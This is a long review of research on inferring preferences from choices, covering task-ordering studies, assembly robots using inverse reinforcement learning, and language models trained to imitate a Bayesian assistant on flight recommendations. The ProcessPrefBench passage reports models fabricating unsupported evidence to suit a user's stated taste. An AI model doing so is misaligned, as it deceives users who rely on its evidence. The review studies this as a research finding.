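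Taste still matters. Respondents rated AI nearly as capable of reading bedtime stories to their child as of scheduling a business meeting, but they were much less willing to delegate the stories, which they found far more rewarding. However, only five people rated each task, and all the choices were hypothetical. Taste and belief can also be correlated. In Yu and colleagues' studies, people who said they disliked thinking expected help to save them more time. An observer therefore can't assume that the two vary independently and that a large enough log will be sufficient to tell them apart.

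To infer a person's tastes from what they delegate, an AI system therefore needs a record of what the person believed it could do at the time. It could note which of its successes and failures the person had seen before each choice, and occasionally ask how long they expect a task to take with its help. It could also show the person what it can do before it draws conclusions, so that fewer of their choices are tests of its abilities.

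In one trial in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), a person twice refused a robot's requests for help, and the robot's estimate of the chance that they would help fell to 0.05. After the robot explained that it could not use scissors, the person agreed to the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 0.8. The person may have been equally willing to help all along and refused at first only because they thought the robot could manage alone.

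## Learning preferences from the order in which people do their tasks

Some jobs give people no say in which tasks they do. If support workers have to clear the whole queue themselves before going home, everyone finishes the same kinds of tickets, but the order can differ. One worker may handle billing disputes in the morning and leave password resets for the afternoon, while another does the reverse. An AI system that prepares account histories in advance would need to know which worker it is helping.

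### Timing and willingness

A worker may leave disputes until last without disliking them more than other people do. Suppose the queue holds one dispute and two resets, and the dispute takes 2 units of effort and each reset takes 1, whenever the worker does them. In any order, a worker with k = 1 loses 4 units of utility and one with k = −1 gains 4, so we can't infer k from the order. We could in the earlier two-day problem only because a dispute left overnight took more effort the next day.

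The order in which people do their tasks can reveal when they prefer to do hard work. *Temporal dynamics of effort discounting* separates this preference from the timing of pay. Participants received their money a month after the experiment whatever they chose, so putting off a task did not delay payment. Delay made a task more attractive only when the task was demanding. People also differ in how steeply they discount future effort, that is, how quickly it seems less unpleasant the further away it is. In *A neuro-computational account of procrastination behavior*, participants who discounted effort more steeply chose "tomorrow" more often in the laboratory and took longer to send back administrative forms from home. How steeply they discounted future rewards or punishments had no significant effect.

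People with the same motive can order their tasks in opposite ways. To cope with stress and mental load, some general practitioners interviewed for *Exploring GPs’ prioritisation dilemmas* began with a few quick cases to make the list look manageable, while others began with the worst case so that they could concentrate on the rest. Task order can also depend on mistaken beliefs. Habbert and Schroeder, in *To build efficacy, eat the frog first*, found that people misunderstand how the order of easy and hard tasks affects their sense of competence, so some may save hard work for last because they wrongly expect the easy tasks to make them feel more capable of it.

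People sometimes do tasks in the order they are listed. In *Allocation of Study Time in Chinese Junior School Students*, pupils with five seconds to study word pairs started with an easy pair 92% of the time when the easy pairs were listed first, and with a difficult pair 60% of the time when the difficult pairs were listed first. An AI system that sorts tasks by difficulty could therefore detect a preference that its own sorting created.

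### Six features of an assembly job

In *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues (2021) tried to predict the order in which people would do the steps of building a model aeroplane after watching them do a shorter job. The aeroplane took 17 steps and almost nine minutes on average. The short job, screwing in bolts and threading wires through spacers, took six steps and less than four minutes. The researchers designed it to include every combination of high and low physical and mental effort.

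The two jobs have no actions in common, so knowing that someone likes to start with the long bolt does not help predict when they will work on a propeller. Nemlekar and colleagues therefore described every action in both jobs using the same six features.

| Feature | Score for one action |
|---|---|
| Same part | 1 if the action uses the same part as the one before, otherwise 0 |
| Same tool | 1 if it uses the same tool as the one before, otherwise 0 |
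| Hard physical work early | (1 − progress) × physical effort |
| Hard physical work late | progress × physical effort |
| Hard mental work early | (1 − progress) × mental effort |
| Hard mental work late | progress × mental effort |

Progress is the share of the job already done. An action with a physical effort of 0.8, done at 25% progress, scores 0.2 for "hard work late" and 0.6 for "hard work early". At 75% progress, the scores are reversed. Using progress instead of minutes or steps lets the same scale fit short and long jobs.

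Each person has a weight for each feature, and the reward for an action is the sum of its feature scores, each multiplied by the person's weight for that feature. Someone with a high weight for "hard physical work late" gets the most reward by leaving the most physically demanding actions until the end.

The early and late scores of an action add up to its effort, and the total effort of the job is the same in every order. Adding the same amount to both weights therefore changes the reward of every order equally and leaves the predictions the same. For example, a person with weights of −1 for late and −3 for early finds all effort unpleasant, and a person with weights of 3 for late and 1 for early enjoys all of it, but both would leave hard work until the end. Because only the difference between the weights affects the order, the method can be used to infer when people want to do hard work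 but not whether they want to do it at all.

### How the method sets the weights

Nemlekar and colleagues used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced, to find each person's weights. The method starts with arbitrary weights and calculates how someone with those weights would behave. When each action has a predictable result, as in assembly, it does this by applying the Boltzmann rule, with beta set to 1, to the total reward of each possible order.

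The program then compares the feature scores it predicts with the person's actual scores. If the person scored higher than predicted on "hard work late", the program raises that feature's weight, and if the person scored lower, it reduces the weight. It repeats this until the predicted and actual scores match. Many patterns of behaviour could produce the same scores, so the method picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one that still matches the scores. This avoids building in habits the person never showed.

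Suppose a worker has two tickets, a dispute with an effort of 0.8 and a reset with an effort of 0.2, and progress is 0 at the first ticket and 50% at the second. Doing the dispute last scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for "hard work late", and doing it first scores 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A worker who does the dispute last on eight days out of ten averages 0.34. With all weights at zero, the program assigns both orders equal probability, which gives an expected score of 0.25, so it raises the weight for "hard work late". At a weight of about 4.6, the probability of doing the dispute last is 80%, and the expected score matches the worker's average.

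If we had seen the worker only once, with the dispute last, the observed score would be 0.4. No finite weight gives an expected score quite that high, so the weight would keep growing until something stopped it. One demonstration can show the direction of a preference but is a poor guide to its strength.

For the aeroplane, the program keeps the weights from the short job and calculates the new scores. It then works backwards from the finished model to find which next action leads to the highest total reward, and predicts that the person will take that action.

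### How well the weights predicted the aeroplane

The 19 participants, all graduate students, tried each action once in both jobs and rated the physical and mental effort it took. They then had five minutes to plan their preferred order for building the model as fast as possible. Some of what looks like taste could be a belief about speed, since someone might put the hardest screws first because they expect to be quicker before their hands get tired.

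The transferred weights predicted 86.6% of the actions correctly, compared with 54.3% for picking at random from the actions available at each step. Random guesses are often right near the end of the job because few actions are left and some can't be done until others are finished. For example, a bolt has to go in before anyone can tighten it.

Random weights are a more informative baseline. They predicted 82.8% of actions without being fitted to any particular person, because a simulated worker who gets some reward for keeping the same part will often go straight from one propeller to the next, as a real person might. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from the constraints of the task and the choice of features. Learning the individual's weights added 3.8 percentage points, or about two thirds of one action per aeroplane.

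The transferred weights helped most at the start, when three actions were possible. With them, the first prediction was right for 11 of the 19 participants, while both baselines were right a third of the time. Nemlekar and colleagues did not try predicting one participant's actions from another's weights, which would have shown more directly how much accuracy depends on knowing the individual.

### Two wrong predictions

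One participant liked to keep working on the same part and to leave physically hard actions until late. In the short job, this person's last three actions also happened to need more mental effort than the first three, so the program also learned a high weight for leaving mentally hard actions until late. For the aeroplane, it predicted that the person would start with the large main wing, which was physically hard but would allow some mentally easy actions to follow, but the person started with a propeller. The program predicted 15 of the 17 actions correctly, and the mistaken weight explains both errors.

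Nemlekar and colleagues attribute such cases to human variability, but the person's preference may not have changed. In a six-step job, two features can easily increase together, and a single demonstration can't separate their influence on the person's choices.

Another participant did mentally demanding actions early in the short job, and the program correctly predicted the first action on the aeroplane. Later it predicted that the person would screw on the propeller hub, the more demanding of the remaining options, but the person left it until the end. The researchers suspect from participants' written comments that this person was afraid of breaking the propellers while handling the rest of the model. Nothing in the short job carried a similar risk, so none of the six weights could represent this worry. An observer who saw only the end of the aeroplane job might have concluded that this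 person saves hard work for last.

### Where the effort values come from

The method infers each participant's weights from the order of their actions and their own ratings of how much effort each action takes. Some participants did the short job in the same order, but the method inferred different weights for them because they had rated the actions differently. For example, doing the long bolt last is evidence that someone prefers to leave hard work until late if they rated it as exhausting, but evidence of very little if they rated it as easy.

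This helps the method account for differences in ability. But it also means that a careless rating changes the inferred preference, and someone has to fill in a questionnaire about every action in the new job before the program can predict anything.

### A robot that fetches the next part

In *Transfer Learning of Human Preferences for Proactive Robot Assistance in Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Dhanaraj and colleagues (2023) used the predictions to control a robot that brought people the parts for the same aeroplane. A reactive robot waited for each request, while a proactive one reached for the part it predicted the person would need and asked before delivering it. When the prediction was wrong, the proactive robot took longer because it first had to return to its starting position.

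The proactive robot also corrected its weights during the job. After a wrong prediction, it combined the actions it had observed so far with its own predictions for the rest of the job, then refitted the weights. The researchers used the recordings of the 18 participants to compare three versions of the program.

| Starting weights | Updated during the job? | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| From the short job | Yes | 81.8% |
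| Random | Yes | 79.2% |
| From the short job | No | 76.9% |

Updating during the longer job added about five percentage points, and the short job added about half as much. A robot that had no earlier data on the person but updated during the longer job did better than one that relied on the short job alone.

Participants waited about 174 seconds for the proactive robot and 184 seconds for the reactive one. The total time, almost ten minutes, did not differ significantly, possibly because the students varied so much in assembly speed. Still, 14 of the 18 preferred the proactive robot, and some said it saved them clicks or having to remember the next step.

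The 2023 system can also partly handle cases like the propeller hub. When a person does an action more than three steps earlier or later than the robot expected, the robot shows a list of possible reasons, such as the space a part takes up, and the person can pick one as a new feature. In a follow-up with ten people, the researchers moved "same part" from the original features to this list. Accuracy was 84% when the robot could add features and 71% when it could only adjust the weights of its existing features. This method would help with fear of breaking something only if that reason were already on the list.

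### Choosing a better short job

Nemlekar and colleagues designed the first short job by hand. *Selecting Source Tasks for Transfer Learning of Human Preferences* (Nemlekar, Sivagnanadasan and colleagues, 2024) automated the choice by testing candidate jobs on simulated people. The program draws many sets of weights, works out how someone with each set would do the job, and groups the sets that lead to equivalent behaviour. If everyone has to do the job in the same order, there is only one group and the job reveals nothing. Two equally large groups provide one bit of information, and four provide two bits.

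However, the short job does not need to distinguish all the groups, because confusing two sets of weights does no harm if they lead to the same behaviour on the aeroplane. The second measure is therefore how often weights that lead to the same behaviour in the short job also do so in the long one. This measure can favour shorter jobs than the first does.

In an online assembly game with 22 players, predictions were 42% correct after the most informative short job and 36% correct after the least informative, which forced everyone into the same order. Both figures were low because many players changed their preferences between jobs or chose poor sequences. In a test with 19 people, a robot and the model aeroplane, predictions were 81% correct after a short job that scored well on the second measure and 75% correct after one that scored badly.

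In the weaker job in the aeroplane test, people could choose their order freely, but all the actions that used the same tool also used the same part, so the robot couldn't learn whether a person would rather keep the tool or the part. A support desk's training queue would have the same flaw if all the disputes came from one customer. A worker who did them in a row might like sticking to one type of ticket or to one customer.

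### Do order preferences carry over to different work?

In *Task-ordering across domains*, 230 participants chose whether to start with the easy or the hard part of a task, and earned a reward only if they succeeded at both. The tasks involved perception, arithmetic, hand–eye control and gambling. Participants showed no general preference for starting with the easy part, and in hand–eye control and gambling they preferred to start with the hard one. Individual preferences were somewhat stable across the four types of task, but people increasingly started with the hard part as they gained experience.

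They may have been learning a better strategy rather than developing a preference. Suppose the hard part takes 2 units of effort and succeeds half the time, the easy part takes 1 unit and succeeds 90% of the time, and a failure ends the attempt. Starting with the hard part takes 2 + 0.5 · 1 = 2.5 units on average, while starting with the easy part takes 1 + 0.9 · 2 = 2.8. Anyone who wants to minimize effort would do better to start with the hard part, regardless of how they feel about timing.

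*Preference-based serial decisions are counterintuitively influenced by emotion regulation and conscientiousness* gives less reason to expect transfer, because it finds no correlation between the order in which people choose things and how they rate whole sequences of experiences. Someone who takes their favourites first when choosing may still prefer sequences that save the favourite for last.

More recent tests of transfer mostly use evidence other than task order. *ProcessPrefBench* (Yang and Liu, 2026) uses 66 cases from two people's conversations with AI assistants, in which a correction or request on one task revealed how the person wanted later work done. Giving language models the earlier conversation, or a summary of the preference, raised their scores for following the preference by 0.20 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 2. It also raised the share of answers with fabricated evidence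 from 5.8% to about 10%. In the examples Yang and Liu describe, a model that had learned that the user liked specific evidence supplied evidence that its materials did not support.

*Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) is closer to the assembly studies because its method learns from demonstrations. A program trained on labelled examples identified the preference behind demonstrations of new tasks with 96.4% accuracy in simulation, but it chose from a fixed list of preferences, most with only two settings. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a set of tests for personalised robots, leaves out preferences that a robot would have to infer from past interactions.

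### Doing without effort ratings

In 2021, Nemlekar and colleagues wrote that inferring effort automatically was an important next step, but their 2023 robot still relied on effort ratings. A robot could instead time people on each action, though the time alone wouldn't show whether a slow action was fiddly, tiring or merely long.

Another approach is to learn a person's preferred order directly, without inferring why they prefer it. *PARAssist* (2026) describes an earlier robot that learned a person's preferred sequence by watching them do their part of a shared job, such as making a pizza, and combined this with feedback from buttons on the table.

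A robot can also learn a person's preferences from how other people did the same task. In *Two-Stage Clustering of Human Preferences for Action Prediction in Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Modi and colleagues (2021) watched 18 people build an IKEA bookcase with 32 connections and no instructions about the order. Most people did similar connections in a row, and a program sorted their sequences into three main groups. It then matched each new person to a group from their first few actions and looked for smaller differences within the group, such as whether they attached each shelf on one side or both before moving on. This predicted which parts the person would need next with 82.0% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a version that grouped people by their individual actions. The method doesn't need effort ratings, but a new set of people would have to build each new piece of furniture first, unless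 it shared some stages with the bookcase.

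## How language-model assistants infer preferences from past choices

The assembly robots relied on features that researchers chose and effort ratings that participants filled in. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. An assistant built on a language model can read a support worker's log as plain text and suggest the next ticket without those features or ratings.

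The earlier examples use explicit models, which store a probability for each hypothesis about the worker. Anyone can look up these probabilities, but they cover only the preferences the designer thought of. A language model might infer that a worker likes being thanked even if nobody listed this as a possibility. However, it produces a suggestion directly from the log, and we can't simply look up what it has inferred about the worker.

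### Right about the choice, wrong about the reason

Suppose disputes take longer than resets and are more demanding. One worker dislikes only long tickets and loses 2 units of utility on each. Another dislikes only demanding tickets and loses 2 units on each. With beta at 1, both choose a reset over a dispute with probability 0.88. The desk then adds address checks, which are long but easy, and fraud alerts, which are short but demanding.

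| | Reset rather than dispute | Fraud alert rather than address check |
|---|---|---|
| Worker who minds time | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Worker who minds demand | 0.88 | 0.12 |

An assistant may have concluded from the old log that the first worker likes easy tickets. At the time, it could predict that worker's choices as well as anyone could have, but it had not identified the preference behind them, so it will now suggest address checks when the worker will usually want fraud alerts.

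An explicit model that initially gave each explanation a probability of 0.5 would still do so after the old choices, because both explanations fit them equally well. It would predict an even split on the new tickets, which would at least show us that we need more evidence. But this would work only if the model's designer had included both time and demand.

### Guessing which flight someone wants

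Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared the two designs on flight bookings. They adapted the task from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), where an assistant learned from how customers worded their requests.

In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights and recommends one to a simulated user, who then reveals which flight they prefer. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, each scaled from 0 to 1. The user has a hidden weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each feature. A weight of −1 for price means a strong preference for cheap flights, and 1 means a strong preference for expensive ones. The user always chooses the flight with the highest weighted sum. There are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users, excluding the one whose weights are all 0.

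The explicit model, called the Bayesian Assistant, starts by assigning equal probability to all 624 possible users. After each round it rules out every user who would have chosen differently, then recommends the flight that scores highest under the remaining users' average weights.

With only duration and price, there would be 24 possible users. Suppose the user chooses a flight with duration 0.1 and price 0.9 over one with duration 0.8 and price 0.3, as 12 of the 24 would. Some of those 12 dislike long flights, but others like expensive ones. The 12 users' weights average −0.54 for duration and +0.29 for price. The user then chooses a flight with duration 0.5 and price 0.2 over one with duration 0.4 and price 0.9. Only three of the 12 would also make this choice, and all three dislike both long flights and high prices.

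After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the assistants on 100 new sets of three flights, where random guessing would be right 33% of the time. They also had 720 people play the role of the assistant for a sample of the simulated users.

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
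| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Most of the language models learned little after the first round, although Llama 3 70B gained 13 percentage points. Asking Gemma to reason step by step did not help, nor did extending the interaction to 30 rounds. Even when the researchers gave Gemma the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of the user's preferences, its recommendations were right only 38% of the time, so it had trouble applying the preferences as well as learning them. All these models are old by late 2026 standards, and Qiu and colleagues did not test any that were trained to reason at length before answering.

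### Training a model to imitate the Bayesian Assistant

Qiu and colleagues then trained three smaller models further on 6,240 recorded interactions, ten for each possible user. In one version, called oracle teaching, the recorded assistant had access to the user's preferences and always recommended the right flight. In the other, called Bayesian teaching, the models learned to imitate the Bayesian Assistant, including its wrong guesses. Each table cell gives accuracy after one round and after five.

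| Model | Before this training | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37%, 37% | 50%, 61% | 57%, 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36%, 38% | 48%, 62% | 57%, 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37%, 37% | 43%, 53% | 55%, 68% |

Imitating the Bayesian Assistant, which makes mistakes, works better than learning the oracle's right answers. The Bayesian Assistant's guesses follow from the evidence so far, so a model can learn how to make them. In the first round, however, the model has no evidence about which flight is right, so it cannot work out the oracle's answer.

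The test users had the same 624 sets of weights as the users in training, though the flights were new, so the transfer tests are more demanding. Without further training, Gemma's final accuracy on hotel recommendations was 66% after Bayesian teaching, 53% after oracle teaching and 37% after neither. In a simulated web shop with real products, where nobody could easily write down all the possible preferences, the figures were 73%, 61% and 54%. Training directly on the shopping task gave even higher accuracy.

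A model can also recommend well without being able to report what the user wants. Qiu and colleagues had the simulated user ask the model questions such as how strongly, from 1 to 5, the user preferred cheap or expensive flights, then worked out which flight the answers implied. For Gemma and Llama, Bayesian teaching raised the accuracy of these implied recommendations from under 50% to 72%. For Qwen, it raised the accuracy of direct recommendations from 37% to 68%, but that of implied ones only from 34% to 36%, barely better than guessing.

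### Real travellers

In a test of real preferences, 500 people rated how much they cared about each flight feature, then chose one flight from each of five sets of three. Models with either kind of extra training improved from round to round, and Bayesian teaching again beat oracle teaching. But every assistant did worse with real people than with simulated users, largely because people's choices did not always match their ratings.

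The untrained models did surprisingly well with real people from the start but did not improve. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) reports that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. This assumption works with most travellers but fails with the simulated users, because half of their non-zero price weights favour expensive flights. On a support desk, an assistant that assumed everyone avoids disputes could seem equally perceptive without having learned anything from the log.

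The models with Bayesian teaching also outperformed the Bayesian Assistant on real people. The Bayesian Assistant assumes that users never make mistakes, so a single careless choice can make it permanently rule out the user's true weights. An explicit model with a finite beta would only lower the probability of those weights. The result therefore shows a problem with strict choice rules rather than with explicit models in general.

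### What the trained models believe

A model that chooses the same flights as the Bayesian Assistant may not reach its choices in the same way. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues examined this, mainly in Gemma, in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (October 2026). Two of the five researchers, Qiu and Linzen, had worked on the original study.

The Bayesian-taught model matched the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the oracle-taught model. The Bayesian-taught model also made more sensible mistakes. When it erred, it gave an average probability of 52% to the Bayesian Assistant's second choice and 17% to its last, while the oracle-taught model gave them 48% and 26%.

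The researchers then trained simple decoders, called linear probes, to read estimates of the user's preferences from the models' internal states. The estimates appeared in the middle layers of both models and were more accurate after Bayesian teaching. But a model may contain an estimate without using it. To test whether the models used their estimates, Tsvilodub and colleagues took the average internal state that goes with a clear preference, such as one for cheap flights, and blended it into the model's state during other conversations. A model that uses its estimates should change its recommendation when the new preference favors a different flight, and otherwise keep it. The Bayesian-taught model did this correctly 77% of the time, and the oracle-taught model 52%, which is close to chance.

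They then passed the decoded estimates to the Bayesian Assistant's formula. For the model with Bayesian teaching, agreement rose only from 84% to 86%, so the model already used its estimates about as well as the formula could. Its remaining errors seem to come mostly from the estimates. For the oracle-taught model, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so its estimates contained information about the user that it didn't use. Llama and Qwen showed the same overall pattern.

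We could in principle use probes to detect whether an assistant thinks a worker minds long or demanding tasks. But the researchers trained their probes on the Bayesian Assistant's known beliefs, and a real support desk has no such known beliefs to train on.

### Learning attitudes to risk

Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, tested newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5, and versions of Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude that were current when they collected the data. The researchers gave the models up to 125 past choices by a simulated investor, then had them advise the investor on 25 new ones.

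In each choice, the investor splits a budget of 100 between two assets whose prices vary. Only one asset will pay out, and both are equally likely to be the one that does. Two numbers describe the investor. Risk aversion sets how quickly extra money loses its value. Disappointment aversion, d, sets how much the worse outcome counts. The better outcome has weight 1/(2 + d), and the worse one has the rest. At d = 0, both count equally, while at d = 0.9, the weights are 0.34 and 0.66.

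For a typical investor, with risk aversion of 0.45 and d = 0.1, GPT-5 needed only five past choices to give advice that was on average less than 5% away from the best split. Kim and colleagues then asked which preferences would best explain GPT-5's advice if that advice were an investor's own choices. With more data, the estimate of risk aversion moved towards the true value, but the estimate of disappointment aversion stayed near zero, even after 125 choices.

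An assistant can miss this investor's disappointment aversion and still give good advice because the aversion makes little difference to what the investor should buy. If the assets cost 5 and 10, the investor should buy 13.1 units of the cheaper one by Kim and colleagues' formula, while someone with the same risk aversion but no disappointment aversion should buy 14.0. Disappointment aversion makes more difference for some other investors. If one asset costs 1.5 times as much as the other, someone with d = 0.9 should buy equal amounts of both, while someone with d = 0 should buy about 2.5 times as much of the cheaper asset as of the other.

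Claude's estimates of both numbers improved for most types of investor as it saw more choices. Gemini's improved mainly for investors who were strongly averse to disappointment. Three standard machine-learning methods with no knowledge of economics also improved on both estimates, so the choices contained the information that GPT-5 missed. The comparison between types of investor can mislead because it divides the error after 125 choices by the error after five, so a model that was nearly right after five would appear to learn little.

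### Letting the language model make the first guess

A system can also combine the two designs. Before the first choice, an explicit model has only its prior, the probabilities it starts with. Researchers usually base a prior on other people's choices, which a new service doesn't have. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, October 2026) takes the prior from a language model instead, and a Bayesian learner then updates it after each choice.

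Utilities have no natural unit, so the researchers prompt the language model for trade-offs in money. For example, they give it a short profile of a Swiss traveller and prompt it to estimate how much this person would pay to save an hour. If the estimate is 30 francs, a minute of travel lowers the traveller's utility as much as losing half a franc. The researchers then rescale these estimates and use them as the centre of the prior for a Boltzmann choice rule.

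Arcanjo and colleagues tested the method on 100 people from each of seven existing sets of choices. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted a person's choice without using any of that person's earlier choices.

| Choices | Uninformed prior | Language model supplies the prior | Language model predicts directly | Prior from other people's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8% | 62.5% | 56.7% | 70.3% |
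| Trips in London | 21.6% | 61.9% | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Cars, US | 33.6% | 52.3% | 47.6% | 64.1% |
| Cars, China | 36.3% | 43.6% | 41.6% | 50.1% |
| Electric or petrol car | 48.5% | 53.5% | 49.4% | 66.0% |
| Beer | 35.1% | 48.2% | 48.3% | 54.0% |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 62.7% | 56.1% | 74.5% |

The language model's prior beat an uninformed one by 5 to 40 percentage points. The largest gain, for London, slightly overstates the benefit because the uninformed prior did worse there than random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time. Predicting choices directly with the same language model was up to 18 points less accurate, and the gap widened on four of the seven sets as more choices came in.

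The language model's prior helps most at the start. For London trips, beer and electric cars, the uninformed prior caught up in accuracy after a single observed choice. On a measure that also penalises confident mistakes, the language model's prior was about as good as a survey of 6 to 40 people. Most of its value came from general knowledge of the task. In four of the sets, it was more accurate before the first choice when the language model had no information about the individual.

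The language model also gave far too narrow a plausible range for each number. The researchers had to widen the ranges about 16-fold before the learner could adapt quickly, so they set the uncertainty themselves.

Direct prediction might do better with a stronger model, since the main experiments used Qwen3-32B, a fairly small one, with its reasoning turned off. Most of the choices were also hypothetical, and only the London trips took place. For a support desk, the same method could be used to estimate how much extra pay a worker would want for taking on a dispute, which is close to what effort discounting measures.

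An earlier hybrid, in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024), gave the language model a smaller role. An explicit model tracked the probabilities and picked two options for the user to compare, and the language model put the comparison into words.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model read a user's past choices, including five rounds of flight choices, and estimate the probabilities of what the user wants. A formula then decides whether to ask a question. Suppose the assistant thinks a worker is equally likely to prefer a ticket for a fraud alert or one for an address check. If the right ticket is worth 1 unit and the wrong one nothing, choosing now is worth 0.5 on average. Asking first is worth 1 minus a penalty for interrupting the worker, so the assistant should ask if that penalty is below 0.5. Across four tasks and several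 penalty sizes, this rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons.

### Learning how someone likes to work

Workers also have preferences about how an assistant behaves, such as how often it asks for confirmation. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant can infer such preferences from a user's reactions. Another language model plays the user, with one of 31 preference settings that it must express through its behaviour without stating it. The assistant sees one earlier conversation with implicit signs of the preference, so the test measures inference from an existing record rather than learning over many sessions.

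Li and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 the earlier conversation and told them to infer the user's preferences from it. Ratings of the user's experience rose by an average of 7.6%. Ratings of how well the assistant followed the preference rose by 18.5%, from 3.28 to 3.88 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The same four language models gave the ratings. Five volunteers rated 20 of the conversations and broadly agreed with the models (correlations of 0.52 to 0.78). However, the comparison group had neither the earlier conversation nor the instruction, so the instruction alone may account for part of the gain. Giving some assistants another user's conversation would have shown how much they learned about the individual.

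*MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) follows 100 simulated users over time. Each user worked with an assistant on 20 problems from each of five problem sets, one problem per session. Every user had three preferences, such as wanting short answers or step-by-step explanations, and corrected the assistant when it violated one. After each session, the assistant wrote notes on what it had learned, which it could read in later sessions. The assistant learns mostly from stated preferences, since users say what was wrong.

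With notes, an assistant based on Llama 3.3 70B needed 1.96 corrections per session instead of 2.98, and the share of problems solved rose from 41.8% to 46.4%. Conversations became about 9% shorter. Most of the improvement in corrections and length came within the first five sessions. But with Qwen 2.5 7B, notes lowered the share of problems solved by one percentage point until the researchers trained the model to write better ones.

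The rise in solved problems depends partly on how Mehri and colleagues designed the simulated users, who ignore helpful information if the assistant presents it in the wrong style. A real person might complain but still use the information.

Nineteen real people also took part in a smaller study with three sessions. When all the problems involved coding, the median conversation in the third session took 6 turns if the assistant kept notes and 10 if it didn't. When the sessions mixed writing, mathematics and coding, it took 4 turns with notes and 8 without. But in the mixed group, conversations with the note-keeping assistant were already two turns shorter in the first session, before it had any notes. Participants also found the personalisation less effective across different kinds of work. Because the researchers gave participants the preferences to follow, the study tested whether an assistant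 can remember corrections, not whether it can discover what someone really wants.

### What a test of effort would need

None of these experiments measures how much people mind effort or lets them take, postpone or avoid a task. Mehri and colleagues use "user effort" to mean the number of corrections. Dong and colleagues account for the burden of answering questions, but they set its size themselves instead of inferring it from what people do.

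The flight task would be easy to adapt by replacing its four flight features with how demanding each ticket is, how long it takes, what it pays and its chance of success. Simulated workers could have a hidden weight for each feature, and some would have to enjoy demanding work. The tickets would also have to separate features that usually go together, as fraud alerts and address checks do. Because we would know the workers' true weights, we could check whether an assistant correctly infers how much each one likes or dislikes demanding work, as well as whether it predicts their choices.

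Real workers have no known weights to check against, so researchers would need a separate measure of how much each worker dislikes effort, such as an effort-discounting task, as well as each worker's success rate on assigned tickets. The workers would also have to do the tickets they chose, because a hypothetical dispute takes no effort.

The assistant should also predict preferences more accurately than a program that always predicts a preference for the easiest task. In Zerna and colleagues' memory experiment, that program would have been right about 61% of people without using any data on their choices. It would have been wrong about everyone who preferred a harder level, so researchers should report accuracy for those people separately. They should then change the terms, for example by paying for attempts instead of solved tickets, and have the assistant predict each worker's choices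 before it receives any made on the new terms.

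## Checking inferred preferences against what people say

We don't know real workers' weights, so we can only compare an estimate of what they value with other evidence. Suppose an AI system infers from a worker's log that the worker dislikes effort (k = 1). We could check this in four ways.

| Check | What we would do | What a pass shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ratings | Have the worker rate how much they like disputes and resets | The worker's own description fits the estimate | Whether effort is the reason, since fear of failure could produce the same ratings |
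| Trait questionnaires | Compare many workers' estimates with their Need for Cognition scores | The estimates reflect something general about people, beyond these tickets | Whether the estimate is right for any one worker |
| Unseen choices | Predict choices that the system has not used | The estimate is good enough for forecasting on similar terms | Why the worker chooses this way |
| Endorsement | Show the worker the estimate and ask if it is right | The worker accepts the description | Whether they would have accepted a different one |

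A failed check is ambiguous too, because the fault may lie with the rating, the questionnaire or the new choices.

### Ratings of what matters

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, studied a decision similar to handing a ticket to AI. Fifty people who handle email at work saw pairs of invented emails and chose which one they would rather have AI draft. The 16 emails covered every combination of four features: urgent or not, hard or easy to write, from an important sender or not, and routine or new. Participants then ranked the features by importance.

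Participants ranked urgency highest, with an average rank of 2.06, compared with 2.18 for effort. But in their choices, effort had a correlation of 0.60 with how strongly they preferred AI help for an email, while urgency had a correlation of about zero.

Lai and colleagues overstate this result by calling it a complete inversion. The two average ranks are nearly the same, and the zero correlation for urgency comes from pooling everyone's choices. If half the participants wanted help with urgent emails to save time, and the other half wanted to write those emails themselves to avoid mistakes, participants could often choose based on urgency and the pooled data would still show no correlation. There was also only one email for each combination of features, so the wording of a few emails could have affected the result.

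The reasons people gave are better evidence that their summaries can mislead. Participants mentioned urgency in 20% of the explanations they gave right after choosing, but 66% of participants mentioned it at the end of the study. Some increase was likely because the final comments were longer and covered nearly three times as many themes. However, mentions of an email's complexity or the effort it required only about doubled, from 15% to 32%.

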